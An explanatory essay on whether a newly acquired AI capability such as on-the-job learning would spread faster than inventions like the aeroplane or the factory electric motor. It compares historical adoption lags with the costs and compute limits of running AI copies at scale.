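# Would a missing AI capability spread faster than a physical invention?

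## What does the comparison with physical inventions claim?

The missing-component argument compares artificial intelligence (AI) with inventions such as the aeroplane, which became practical when their builders solved one last problem, because they already had everything else they needed. People who make the argument think that today's AI systems, which can do a great deal, may also lack one ability that would make their other abilities far more useful. If they are right, AI's usefulness could jump when that ability arrives.

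How much the jump would matter depends on how fast it spread. Manufacturers had to build every aeroplane separately, and flying them required trained pilots and airfields. A developer can copy software for almost nothing and sell access to it over the internet the same day. This seems to favour AI by a wide margin, though how wide is an open question, because firms still have to work out what to do with a new ability and running AI takes computing power that is often scarce.

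### The missing component

In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a 1901 lecture to the Western Society of Engineers, Wilbur Wright explained that engineers could already build both wings that would carry a machine and engines light enough to drive it, and that the only remaining problem was balancing and steering. He and his brother Orville solved it and made the first powered flight on 17 December 1903 (Today in Science History).

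Carried over to AI, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some inventions need several parts working together, and while one part is missing the others are worth little.
2. If the other parts are already available, supplying the last one makes the whole invention practical at once, even if that last step was a small one.
3. AI has many abilities but lacks one on which much of the value of the rest depends.
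4. The arrival of this missing capability would therefore make AI far more useful within a short time.

Wright had good evidence for the first premise. He told the engineers that a flying machine weighing 8,000 pounds had already lifted itself and kept up a speed of 30 to 40 miles an hour, but it failed because nobody could balance or steer it.

Writers on AI often call the last part a "missing gear". The forum essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* uses the image of "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". *Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki page on the idea, distinguishes it from two related ideas. A "secret sauce" would be a huge conceptual breakthrough, whereas a missing gear can be small. A "payoff threshold" is any point beyond which a technology's usefulness rises sharply, whatever brought it to that point.

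The research group AI Impacts was unconvinced. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (about 2018) argues that people who see a large prize beyond a threshold will spend heavily to reach it, until the cost cancels most of the gain. Its example is an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres per second. Makers would spend nearly a hundred times as much to produce that gun, so its price would rise too and value for money would hardly jump. The argument holds only if the makers know where the threshold is, a doubt that the wiki page also raises. Wright could name his missing part two years ahead, but AI researchers have a poorer record. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning each looked like the last obstacle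 until developers made progress on it.

The first premise also fits AI less well, because an AI that lacks one skill can work alongside a person who has it, whereas a wing without control is close to useless. AI Impacts gives the example of car navigation, which computers took over long before they could drive, because human drivers did the rest. The more people can fill such gaps, the more of an AI's value comes before it gains the missing skill, and the smaller the jump when it does.

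### The running example: learning on the job

From here on, the example of a missing capability is on-the-job learning, the ability to learn a particular job from experience and instruction, as a new employee does. Researchers usually call the technical problem continual learning, and according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* it often comes first when they list what AI still lacks.

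The difficulty comes from how developers build these systems. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and those numbers stay fixed while customers use the model. Within a session, the model can learn from a firm's documents and a user's corrections, but it loses that learning when the session ends, which the same essay compares to amnesia. Products can save notes and feed them back in later, but having notes about a skill is very different from having the skill. *Continual Learning*, a blog post from November 2025, reports that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues measured AI against the range of human mental abilities and found effectively no progress on storing long-term memories.

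Learning on the job might be the part that holds back the others. Patel notes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that employers often say a new hire is no net help for six months or more. An AI may know more law or accounting than the new hire but never become more useful to the firm than it was on its first day.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes a disagreement about how wide the gap is. Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, both see a major bottleneck. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. It might also be possible to leave the model's parameters unchanged. If its context window, the material it can take into account at one time, grew large enough to hold six months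 of work, the model could draw on the whole apprenticeship. Which method succeeds matters little for the question of spread, so long as the AI gets better at the job it is doing.

### Sudden arrival and fast spread

Discussions of AI often conflate whether a capability arrives suddenly with whether it spreads quickly once it exists.

Suddenness is a property of the technology itself, while spread depends on what people do afterwards. AI Impacts calls an advance a discontinuity when it puts some measure of progress well above its past trend, and expresses the size of the jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. By this measure, computer chess had a discontinuity of a little over five years in 2007. The Wrights' flight was a clear first, but according to Today in Science History, no one had yet grasped its full significance when *The Popular Science Monthly* published a survey of aeronautics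 three months later.

Tom Davidson made the same distinction for AI, between "capabilities takeoff" and "impact takeoff", in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, written in 2023 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He guessed that it would take about three years to go from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. He guessed that it would take about ten years to go from AI actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%, provided that the AI did what its makers intended. He expected the second change to take longer because of ordinary delays in putting technology to use, resistance by workers and organisations that stood to lose, and caution about handing over decisions. He was not confident in the numbers, and they are now old.

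The two answers can come apart in either direction. Patel expects on-the-job learning to arrive by degrees, with a weak first version and perhaps five to ten more years before it matches a person, but he expects AI that really had human-like skills to spread very fast. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold nearly the reverse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they allow that AI methods may improve suddenly, and deny that the economy would feel it suddenly. A reply to them, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, makes the converse point that gradual effects would not prove the technology itself had advanced gradually. (Whether fast spread can by itself turn a gradual advance into an abrupt change is a further dispute.)

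### From first demonstration to economic effect

Between a first demonstration and a visible effect on the economy lie at least five stages.

| Stage | An aeroplane | An AI that learns on the job |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction by others | Rival builders make a machine that flies | Rival developers build a model with the same ability |
| Production of copies | Factories turn out airframes and engines | The developer copies a file and finds computers to run it |
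| Distribution | Makers deliver machines to places with airfields and mechanics | Users reach the model through cloud services they already have |
| Uptake | Buyers fly them | People and firms give it work |
| Reorganisation of work | Armies, postal services and travellers change their routines | Firms change roles, procedures and supervision |

Three terms go with these stages. Deployment means making a capability available to users, which includes production and distribution. Uptake means that people and firms use what is available. Diffusion is the whole process by which use spreads and people reorganise work around the technology. If a company switches on a new feature for all its customers overnight, deployment is finished, but uptake may be close to zero the next morning.

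Software seems to shorten the production and distribution stages. Copying a trained model costs little, though running each copy requires computing power, called inference compute. Distribution can be nearly instant where customers already have an account and a connection. Whether software also shortens reproduction is harder to predict, because that depends on how easily rivals can work out what the first developer did. Uptake and reorganisation happen inside households and firms, and easier copying may not change them much.

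The table omits the work of turning a method into a product, which Narayanan treats as a separate stage in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same project. His example is the step from a language model to a code editor built around it. A developer who can copy the model for free still has to design the editor.

### What removing a stage is worth

An example with invented numbers shows why the division into stages matters. Suppose reproduction takes 3 years, production and distribution together take 7, and reorganisation, including uptake, takes 10. If each stage starts only when the previous one ends, the economic effect comes after 20 years. If software removed production and distribution altogether, the total would fall to 13 years, a reduction of about a third. Further improvements in copying could not reduce it any more.

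The result depends on how the 20 years divide up. If production and distribution take 15 years, reorganisation only 2, and reproduction still 3, the same change cuts the total from 20 years to 5. So someone who expects AI to spread several times faster than a machine must believe either that factories and delivery caused most of the delay in the past, or that AI will shorten the other stages too.

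Real stages also overlap. Early buyers may start to experiment while factories are still expanding. If reorganisation therefore begins three years into production, the physical invention in the first set of numbers takes 16 years. The total without production and distribution is still 13, so software saves 3 years instead of 7. Overlap can help software too. An aeroplane builder with one workshop cannot supply the world, but an AI developer with enough computing power might supply a large part of it without waiting for rivals to catch up. Customers could then begin to reorganise at once, which would reduce the 13 years to 10. The total would be lower still if firms had already changed some of their routines to suit earlier AI.

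In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They write that deployment of new AI capabilities is now instantaneous, but that it is only one of many steps in diffusion, and that removing the delay in deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They think diffusion feels much faster than it is because people now have to decide about each new use as soon as they hear of it, whereas they once put off the decision for years because of the price of a computer.

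### The two cases

An AI capability could spread faster than the aeroplane did because nobody has to build a factory for each new version, and customers already own the screens and connections. An AI that learned on the job might shorten the later stages of adoption too, since it could adapt to the firm instead of requiring the firm to adapt to it. It would be close to a drop-in replacement, meaning an AI that takes over a person's work without changes to the surrounding tools, roles or procedures. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* borrows the writer Steven Byrnes's comparison with skilled immigrants, who fit into an economy straight away. An AI with their abilities could do the same, after reading a firm's files in minutes. A firm could also take on another copy of a model that had already done the job well, which avoids the risk of hiring someone unknown. On this view, existing AI has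 been adopted slowly because it lacks the missing capability, so its slow uptake is a poor guide to how fast an AI with that capability would spread.

The argument against faster spread is that copying an AI does not speed up the other stages of adoption. As Narayanan and Kapoor put it in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, adoption is about "software use, not availability", and people need time to change their habits and to learn where a new tool fails. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so even an AI that could learn on the job might have to learn separately in each workplace, and privacy rules could stop it from using in one workplace what it learned in another. *AGI is not a milestone*, also by Narayanan and Kapoor, says that any advance in capability has to be followed by useful products, trained workers, changed organisations, and laws and norms that permit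 the use. The two are extremely sceptical that drop-in replacements could bypass this work. A RAND primer on productivity also warns that gains usually lag behind breakthroughs, and that AI may need large complementary investments and redesigned organisations before it raises productivity. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread through the economy, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, however capable it becomes.

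## How fast did physical inventions spread, and what held them back?

Physical inventions of the past two centuries typically took decades to spread, as electricity did, though the delays have become shorter over time. The delays had several causes, and cheap copying would have removed only some of them.

### Adoption lags across countries

In one of the broadest estimates, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied how 166 countries adopted 15 technologies, ranging from steamships, railways and telegraphs to personal computers, mobile phones and MRI scanners. They found that countries adopted these technologies on average 45 years after their invention.

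The 45-year adoption lag ends when a country starts to use a technology at all. An adoption lag normally runs until a stated share of people or firms uses the technology, but here that share is close to zero, so the figure doesn't measure how long an invention took to become common. It is also an average over rich and poor countries, some of which waited far less.

Direct records of adoption are rare, so Comin and Hobijn estimated when each country adopted a technology from figures for later use, such as the tonnage of merchant ships. In their model, use of a technology grows fast at first and then more slowly, so a country where growth is still slowing sharply must have started recently. They fitted the curve to American data first, because they trusted those most, and then used it to date the start in every other country. The method dates the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in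 the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the estimated American lag is 25 years.

The method often fails to give a plausible adoption date. Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, which has the same title and an average lag of 47 years, had enough data for 1,278 pairs of a country and a technology. For nearly a third of these, the method put adoption more than ten years before the invention, so Comin and Hobijn excluded them. The remaining lags vary widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation, and differences between countries account for 18%. The 45-year average is therefore a weak forecast for any one invention, and it matters a great deal which past inventions AI resembles.

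Newer technologies arrived sooner. According to Comin and Hobijn, this acceleration runs through the whole two centuries, so it began long before computers. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000. Part of that fall may be an artifact of the data, because a technology invented in 2005 cannot yet have a lag of 40 years, and a country that still hasn't adopted a technology has no lag to count.

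Inventions have reached countries faster over time, but countries have not used them equally. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that the gap between when rich and poor countries adopted technologies shrank, while the gap in how much they eventually used them grew. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies 53% as intensively as advanced ones, though they see the gap starting to close for technologies that appeared after 2000.

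### What caused the delays

In 1899, electric motors accounted for less than 5% of the 9.9 million horsepower that drove machinery in American factories. By 1929, they accounted for about 78% of 43 million horsepower (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Manufacturers had to produce enough motors to increase capacity about seventyfold in thirty years.

**Few manufacturers would write off equipment before it wore out.** If a factory owner had already paid for a working steam engine, an electric motor was worth buying only if it saved enough in running costs to cover its whole price. In 1962, a shoe factory in Maine was still using an electric motor to turn its old-fashioned overhead shafts.

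**Laying networks.** Thomas Edison opened the first commercial central power station in the United States in 1882. In 1940, 78.7% of occupied American homes had electric light, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Factories also had to wait for the network. David and Wright (1999) found in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that electrification gained real momentum only after 1914–1917, when regional utilities cut their rates. The cuts depended on regulatory change as well as engineering, because utilities could build large regional systems only after they escaped regulation by individual towns.

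**Training people.** The evidence is thinner, but it suggests that even specialists learned slowly. At meetings between 1895 and 1904, American engineers argued about the best way to connect motors to machines. In 1926 an engineer at General Electric, which made the motors, still thought it hard to say which method was better without knowing all of a factory's conditions.

**Redesigning work.** The best-known example of this delay is the electric motor, which had all the other problems as well.

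### The electric motor in the factory

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied in 1990 by comparing computers to electric motors in factories, and he restated the reply in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). He said that by the late 1980s the American economy had gone about as far with computers as its factories had gone with electricity at the start of the twentieth century, and that the main gains from electricity did not come until the 1920s.

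In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if another layout would have suited the work better.

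At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. In 1895, for example, a single motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. Other owners divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft to drive them. This "group drive" typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was usually only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product, so the saving made little difference to total costs.

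The large gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor. Without the shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and move materials with overhead cranes. They could also build single-storey factories with lighter walls and roofs, and change one department without stopping the others. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, told engineers in 1901 that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

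Manufacturers knew about the gains by 1901, but most did not get them for another twenty years. Motors supplied about a quarter of factory power in 1909 and just over half in 1919, and unit drive became the usual arrangement only after the First World War. David and Wright date the effect on productivity to the same period. American manufacturing output, relative to the labour and capital used, had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Productivity grew faster than in the previous decade in thirteen of the fourteen main industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

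David and Wright credit other changes besides electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers hired more selectively and kept workers longer, which suited the new factories, where a disruption in one place could hold up everything else. Easy investment conditions also helped firms build new plants.

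### What free motors would have changed

Suppose a factory owner could have had any number of free motors the next day. Devine estimates that driving the machinery, including the fuel, probably accounted for about a twentieth of the total cost of production, and free motors would have removed only part of that. The owner would still have needed a supply of electricity, machine tools that a motor could drive directly, and a building with a new layout. Adapting the tools alone took years. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had converted only 30% of their range to unit drive, and in 1928 a textbook still described motors built into machine tools as a trend.

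In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company came close to this when it announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free. The offer is weak evidence because it came from a single utility and customers still had to pay for the power, and Devine believes that utilities did speed up the change. But the company used engineers to sell the service because plugging in motors would not automatically make a manufacturer produce more.

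If motors had been free, more owners of new factories would probably have chosen unit drive sooner. Unit drive often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle the heaviest load on its own machine. In the 1890s this was the main reason engineers advised against unit drive for all but the largest machines. Owners of old factories would have gained much less from free motors, because they would still have had to decide when to give up a building that worked.

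David's explanation therefore holds up fairly well if "redesign" includes the new buildings and tools as well as the new routines. The slow growth of the power network was a large, separate cause.

### Electricity, computing and AI on one clock

David warned against using the history of the motor as a timetable. He found that the share of mechanical power supplied by motors on the factory floor grew by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, and that computers' share of the services from business equipment grew by 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997. He thought such matches were more likely than not coincidental.

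*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) dates the same three milestones for several technologies: a breakthrough, a first usable product and a "mass standard" (the version that brought the technology to a wide public).

| Technology | Breakthrough | First usable product | Mass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Edison's lamp and first power station, 1879–82 | Power line from Niagara Falls, 1896 | No date |
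| Computing | Microprocessor, 1971 | First mass-market personal computers, 1977 | IBM PC, 1981 |
| AI | AlexNet, an image-recognition system, 2012 | GPT-2, a text generator, 2019 | ChatGPT, 2022 |

Based on these dates, the step from breakthrough to product took 14 years for electricity and about six for both computing and AI. The step from product to standard took about four years for computing and AI. Esposito and Zhang conclude that the first step has become shorter and the second has stayed the same, although they have only two cases for the second.

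The first conclusion depends heavily on the choice of 1896. Frank Sprague began selling reliable motors of useful size in 1885, and 250 of them were running in American cities by late 1886. If his motor was the first usable product, electricity took three to six years, and there was no acceleration. But 1896 is also defensible, because most factories eventually bought cheap power from a distance.

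The dates for the other two technologies, AI and computing, are just as uncertain. Few people used GPT-2 for work, and if ChatGPT was the first usable AI product, the wait between breakthrough and product was ten years. If the breakthrough was the transformer, the 2017 design both systems use, GPT-2 followed in less than two years. Dating computing from 1971 leaves out the mainframes that large organisations already had.

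Even if the dates are right, the arrival of a mass standard is a poor sign that a technology has spread. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC appeared, 25% of employed American adults used a computer at work. The share was 46% in 1993 and 56% in 2003, 26 years after the first mass-market machines. The time a technology takes to reach a mass standard better measures how soon sellers found a product people wanted than how long buyers took to change their work. Measured from GPT-2, use of AI at work has spread faster than the personal computer did and about as fast as the internet.

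### How much of the delay was physical?

No one seems to have measured the division directly, but the dates for the factory motor put rough limits on it. Sprague's motors went on sale in 1885, and 44 years later, in 1929, motors supplied 78% of factory power.

The replacement and redesign of factories could account for anything from about a quarter to more than four fifths of the 44-year delay, depending on when power stopped being the real obstacle. If expensive electricity held back everything until 1917, the power network accounts for 32 years, and replacement and redesign for the other 12. But a large firm did not have to wait for the utilities. By early 1892 General Electric was running group drive with 43 motors at its works in Schenectady, New York, and between 1899 and 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 60 to 70% of their motor capacity. If power was no longer the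 real obstacle after 1892, replacement and redesign account for 37 years.

These 12 to 37 years include both organisational delay, while owners worked out a better layout, and physical delay, while they waited for old plants to wear out. The dates cannot separate the two, because a new building often replaced the old plant and introduced the better layout at the same time. An AI capability may avoid most of the physical delay if it runs on equipment that firms already own. It would also avoid the 7 to 32 years spent waiting for power, unless computing power turned out to be as scarce as cheap electricity once was.

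## What does it cost to copy an AI capability and run the copies?

Copying a trained AI model costs almost nothing, but running the copy can be expensive because it needs chips, memory and electricity for as long as it works. A developer that taught its model to learn on the job would therefore not need to build anything like a motor factory, but it might have too few computers to serve everyone who wanted to use the model.

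### The file and the machines

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model. It has about a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes in a compact format, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). A laptop can store that much. The file contains all of the model's capabilities, and anyone who has it can copy it as often as they like.

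Running the model for many people takes far more equipment. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI computing, bases its estimates on racks of 72 Nvidia chips. One rack can serve hundreds of people at once, and by the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold enough GB200 and GB300 chips to fill about 48,000 racks. These racks are the nearest thing AI has to a stock of motors or aeroplanes, but they can quickly switch to a better model, whereas a better aeroplane design requires building new aeroplanes.

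### How many copies can run at once?

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word, and each token takes a roughly fixed number of arithmetic operations. That gives a simple formula:

copies = usable inference compute ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second per copy)

Suppose a developer can use 3×10^20 operations per second, its model needs 4×10^11 operations per token, and each copy writes 50 tokens per second. One copy then uses 2×10^13 operations per second, so the developer can run 15 million copies.

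These illustrative inputs are close to real ones. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that in 2025 OpenAI had about 10^25 usable operations a day for running models, or 1.2×10^20 per second. This figure accounts for Epoch's assumption that chips reach only 5 to 30% of their theoretical speed at this work. Epoch estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's model at the time, used between 1×10^11 and 6×10^11 operations per token. At 50 tokens per second per copy, OpenAI could run between 4 million and 23 million copies. Tom Davidson's earlier forecast, quoted in *Counting AGIs*, was 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. His GPT-5 figure was slightly below Epoch's range.

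How much human work a copy can do depends on how many tokens the work takes. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a programming task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour day of such work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens. A copy that writes 50 tokens per second around the clock produces 4.3 million a day. The 15 million copies could therefore do the work of 8 million to 81 million people, but only on tasks that the model can do. For OpenAI's actual chips, Epoch's central estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million.

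### Why memory lowers the figure

The formula counts only arithmetic, and chips often spend their time waiting for data instead.

When a model receives a request, it reads the whole input and stores some intermediate results for every token. It then writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory again, along with the stored results for that user. A rack can fetch the parameters once and use them to write the next token for hundreds of users. In Epoch's simplified model, a rack gains from extra users until it has about 870, if each sends 8,000 tokens of input. But the rack has to fetch each session's stored results separately, and these grow with the length of the session.

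Long sessions therefore need much more computing power than short ones. Epoch estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second if every request to Kimi K2.6 had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if every request had 128,000. At 35 tokens per second per session, the slowest speed Epoch treats as acceptable, the chips could run about 570 million short sessions or 14 million long ones. Some of this fortyfold drop comes from processing sixteen times as much input. Developers can avoid much of the repeated processing by storing results from one step to the next, but this uses more memory.

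Customers also now want long sessions most. AI agents, which work through many steps on their own, repeatedly reread the same documents and code. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that such sessions have grown quickly since November 2025 and now dominate commercial use. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people used 1.4 trillion, according to *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026).

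On-the-job learning could need even more memory. If an AI learned a job by keeping six months of work in its context window, every session would have a very long context. If it learned by changing its parameters, each firm might need a private version of the model. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, enough for 26 complete versions of Kimi K2.6 and almost nothing else, and fetching the parameters once could no longer serve several unrelated customers. A developer could avoid most of this by storing only a small set of changes for each firm, if that were enough to hold what the AI had learned. The number of customers a developer can serve may therefore depend heavily on which method it uses.

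### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models use many tokens because they work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran seven benchmarks, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 produced more than 44 million tokens, while GPT-4o, which answers directly, produced about 5.5 million. In the formula, longer reasoning leaves the number of copies unchanged, but each copy takes eight times as long to finish a task, so the same chips do an eighth of the work.

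Early reasoning models also cost 10 to 80 times more per token than other models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that their price per token fell from 83 times the ordinary price to about half the ordinary price within two quarters, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a cheap rival. Competition removed the premium much faster than anyone could have built new data centres, but it did not reduce the number of tokens the models used.

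### Supply and demand in 2026

In May 2026 Epoch estimated that the world's capacity to run models was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. It estimated that software engineers who use AI every day could alone demand 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second. The low end is what they would use if they all used AI as much as the average Meta employee, and the high end is what they would use if they all spent $300 a day, the limit Apple reportedly sets for some of its engineers.

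The chips could meet even the high figure with capacity to spare if they processed 20 billion tokens per second and requests were short, but at 500 million they could not come close. If demand really grows tenfold a year, a fivefold surplus would disappear in about eight months.

The comparison is rough, as Epoch admits. Outsiders don't know how large the models behind most of these tokens are, and a small model needs far fewer operations per token than a large one. Supply may also be growing faster than Epoch thought in May. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li finds that raw computing power grew 2.6 times, but capacity for agents' work grew 4.6 times. That is still less than half the estimated growth in demand, and in November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply.

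Developers cannot get all the chips they want because the makers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, cannot keep up with demand. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) treats this memory as the main limit on chip production through 2027, and adds that data-centre construction could delay the use of finished chips. Each site also needs a power supply, and by January 2026 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity comparable to New York State's peak use, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Money is less of an obstacle, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

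Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, a developer would have to wait a little under two years for a tenfold increase. But You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of only 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales continue to grow at that pace, growth in total capacity must eventually slow to the same rate, and a tenfold increase will then take two and a half years.

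The technology analyst Benedict Evans thinks the shortage will pass. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, he points to a trillion dollars or more of upcoming data-centre spending and says the shortage in the first half of 2026 came from sudden demand in essentially one use, software development. He may be right about the supply, but if programmers alone could cause a shortage, a capability useful in every office could cause a much worse one.

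Li and Bye worry that there could be a glut of AI chips without some new reason to use AI. They calculate that the chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run enough of today's best agents to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. If only a fifth of that computing power served paying customers, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. On recent trends, the leading developers' yearly revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A missing capability might be such a reason to use AI, and if it arrived during a glut, the chips to run it would already be available.

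### The falling price of a capability

The cost depends on the number of operations as well as the chips, and developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that the price fell by a factor of 13 each year. In early 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

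The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches that level, by a factor of about 75 a year. Two years later, it is falling by a factor of 4.7 a year. A missing capability would be most expensive on the day it arrived. If an AI that learned on the job cost ten times as much as an employee at first, it would cost less than the employee after about six months at the early rate.

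Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. Based on posted prices for 3,208 models, the price per token, adjusted for quality, roughly halves each year. At that rate the same AI would take more than three years to become cheaper than the employee. The price per completed task has stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens, which has cancelled the saving. The two results probably differ in part because Roodman and Bye follow only the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. A customer who needs the same work as last year can save a great deal by switching to a cheap new model, but one who always buys the newest model may save nothing.

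Zhu's figure also depends on which tests are used. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the training data hardly affects the ranking of models, but it changes the yearly rate by about two thirds. Roodman and Bye warn that their numbers are not exact either. Answering a benchmark question is also much simpler than doing six months of work in an accounts department.

A lower price does not always mean that more copies can run. A developer that halves the operations needed for each task can do twice the work on the same chips, but one that only accepts a smaller profit can do no more than before. Customers also tend to use more when prices fall. Fan (2026), in *AI efficiency fuels Jevons Paradox debate over HBM demand*, notes that total demand for memory could rise even as the cost of each task falls.

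### Moving existing chips to new work

A developer with a valuable new capability can run more copies without waiting for new chips if it can reassign chips from other work. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power to run models in 2025. If it had paused all training and research, it could have run a little over twice as many copies.

Other companies' chips are a much larger reserve. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Together, the two estimates imply that OpenAI was running its models on roughly 4 to 7% of the world's supply. If it had every AI chip in the world and used them all to run models, it could have increased that work by a factor of 15 to 23.

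No developer will get that far, because rivals own many of the chips and will want them for their own versions, and other owners have promised theirs to customers. A developer also has reason not to pause its research. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* disputes the common assumption that a developer will train an AI on a large cluster and then run millions of copies on the same machines. A developer that wants an even better model next year needs those machines for training.

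Still, chips can move to better-paid work quickly. Agents went from rapid growth to dominating commercial use in the nine months before August 2026, too short a time for new data centres to explain the whole change. If the shortage gets worse, Epoch expects the price of large models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones, leaving the large models to customers with the most valuable work. A capability that had really been missing would be valuable enough to get chips before most other uses.

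### Capable of the work, or able to replace the workers

Davidson accounts for the supply of copies in his forecasts. In his full report for Open Philanthropy, he distinguishes tasks that AI can "readily perform" from tasks that it can "readily automate". AI can readily perform a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. It can readily automate the task if there is also enough computing power to run copies in place of everyone who does it.

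Suppose the AI in the worked example could readily perform everything that America's 100 million knowledge workers do. Its 15 million copies could automate only 8% of those jobs if they did the work of 8 million people, but 81% if they did the work of 81 million. The model would be equally capable in both cases and would get the same score on any test that one copy can take.

Davidson had good reason to choose the stricter definition, because he wanted to know when AI could replace all human mental work combined, and a single copy cannot do that, however capable it is. In a simplified version of his model, he assumed that enough copies would be available soon after AI became capable of a task, and found this a tolerable approximation. The shortages of 2026 make that assumption look less safe for agents that need long sessions. His definition also does not cover actual use, since the model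 ignores delays between developing an AI and deploying it.

### How much of the production stage is left?

Whether AI skips the production stage depends on how many people want the new capability at once. The table starts from OpenAI's position in late 2025. The waiting times in the first two rows are guesses, and the third row follows from the growth rates above.

| Demand, compared with what the developer already serves | Where the computing power comes from | Likely wait |
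|---|---|---|
| Up to about 2 times | The developer's own training and research chips | Days or weeks |
| Up to about 15–23 times, at the very most | Chips that other companies now use | Months, if the owners will sell |
| More than that | New chips and data centres | About 2 to 2.5 years for each further tenfold increase |

On Epoch's central estimate of 7 million workers, the ceiling in the second row corresponds to 106 to 159 million workers, or slightly more than all the knowledge workers in the United States. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A version that kept months of work in memory would reach far fewer people, while models that need less compute would reach more. Li and Bye find that the chips made through 2027 could run about 1.9 billion copies of an efficient open-weight model, compared with 33 to 171 million copies of the best models.

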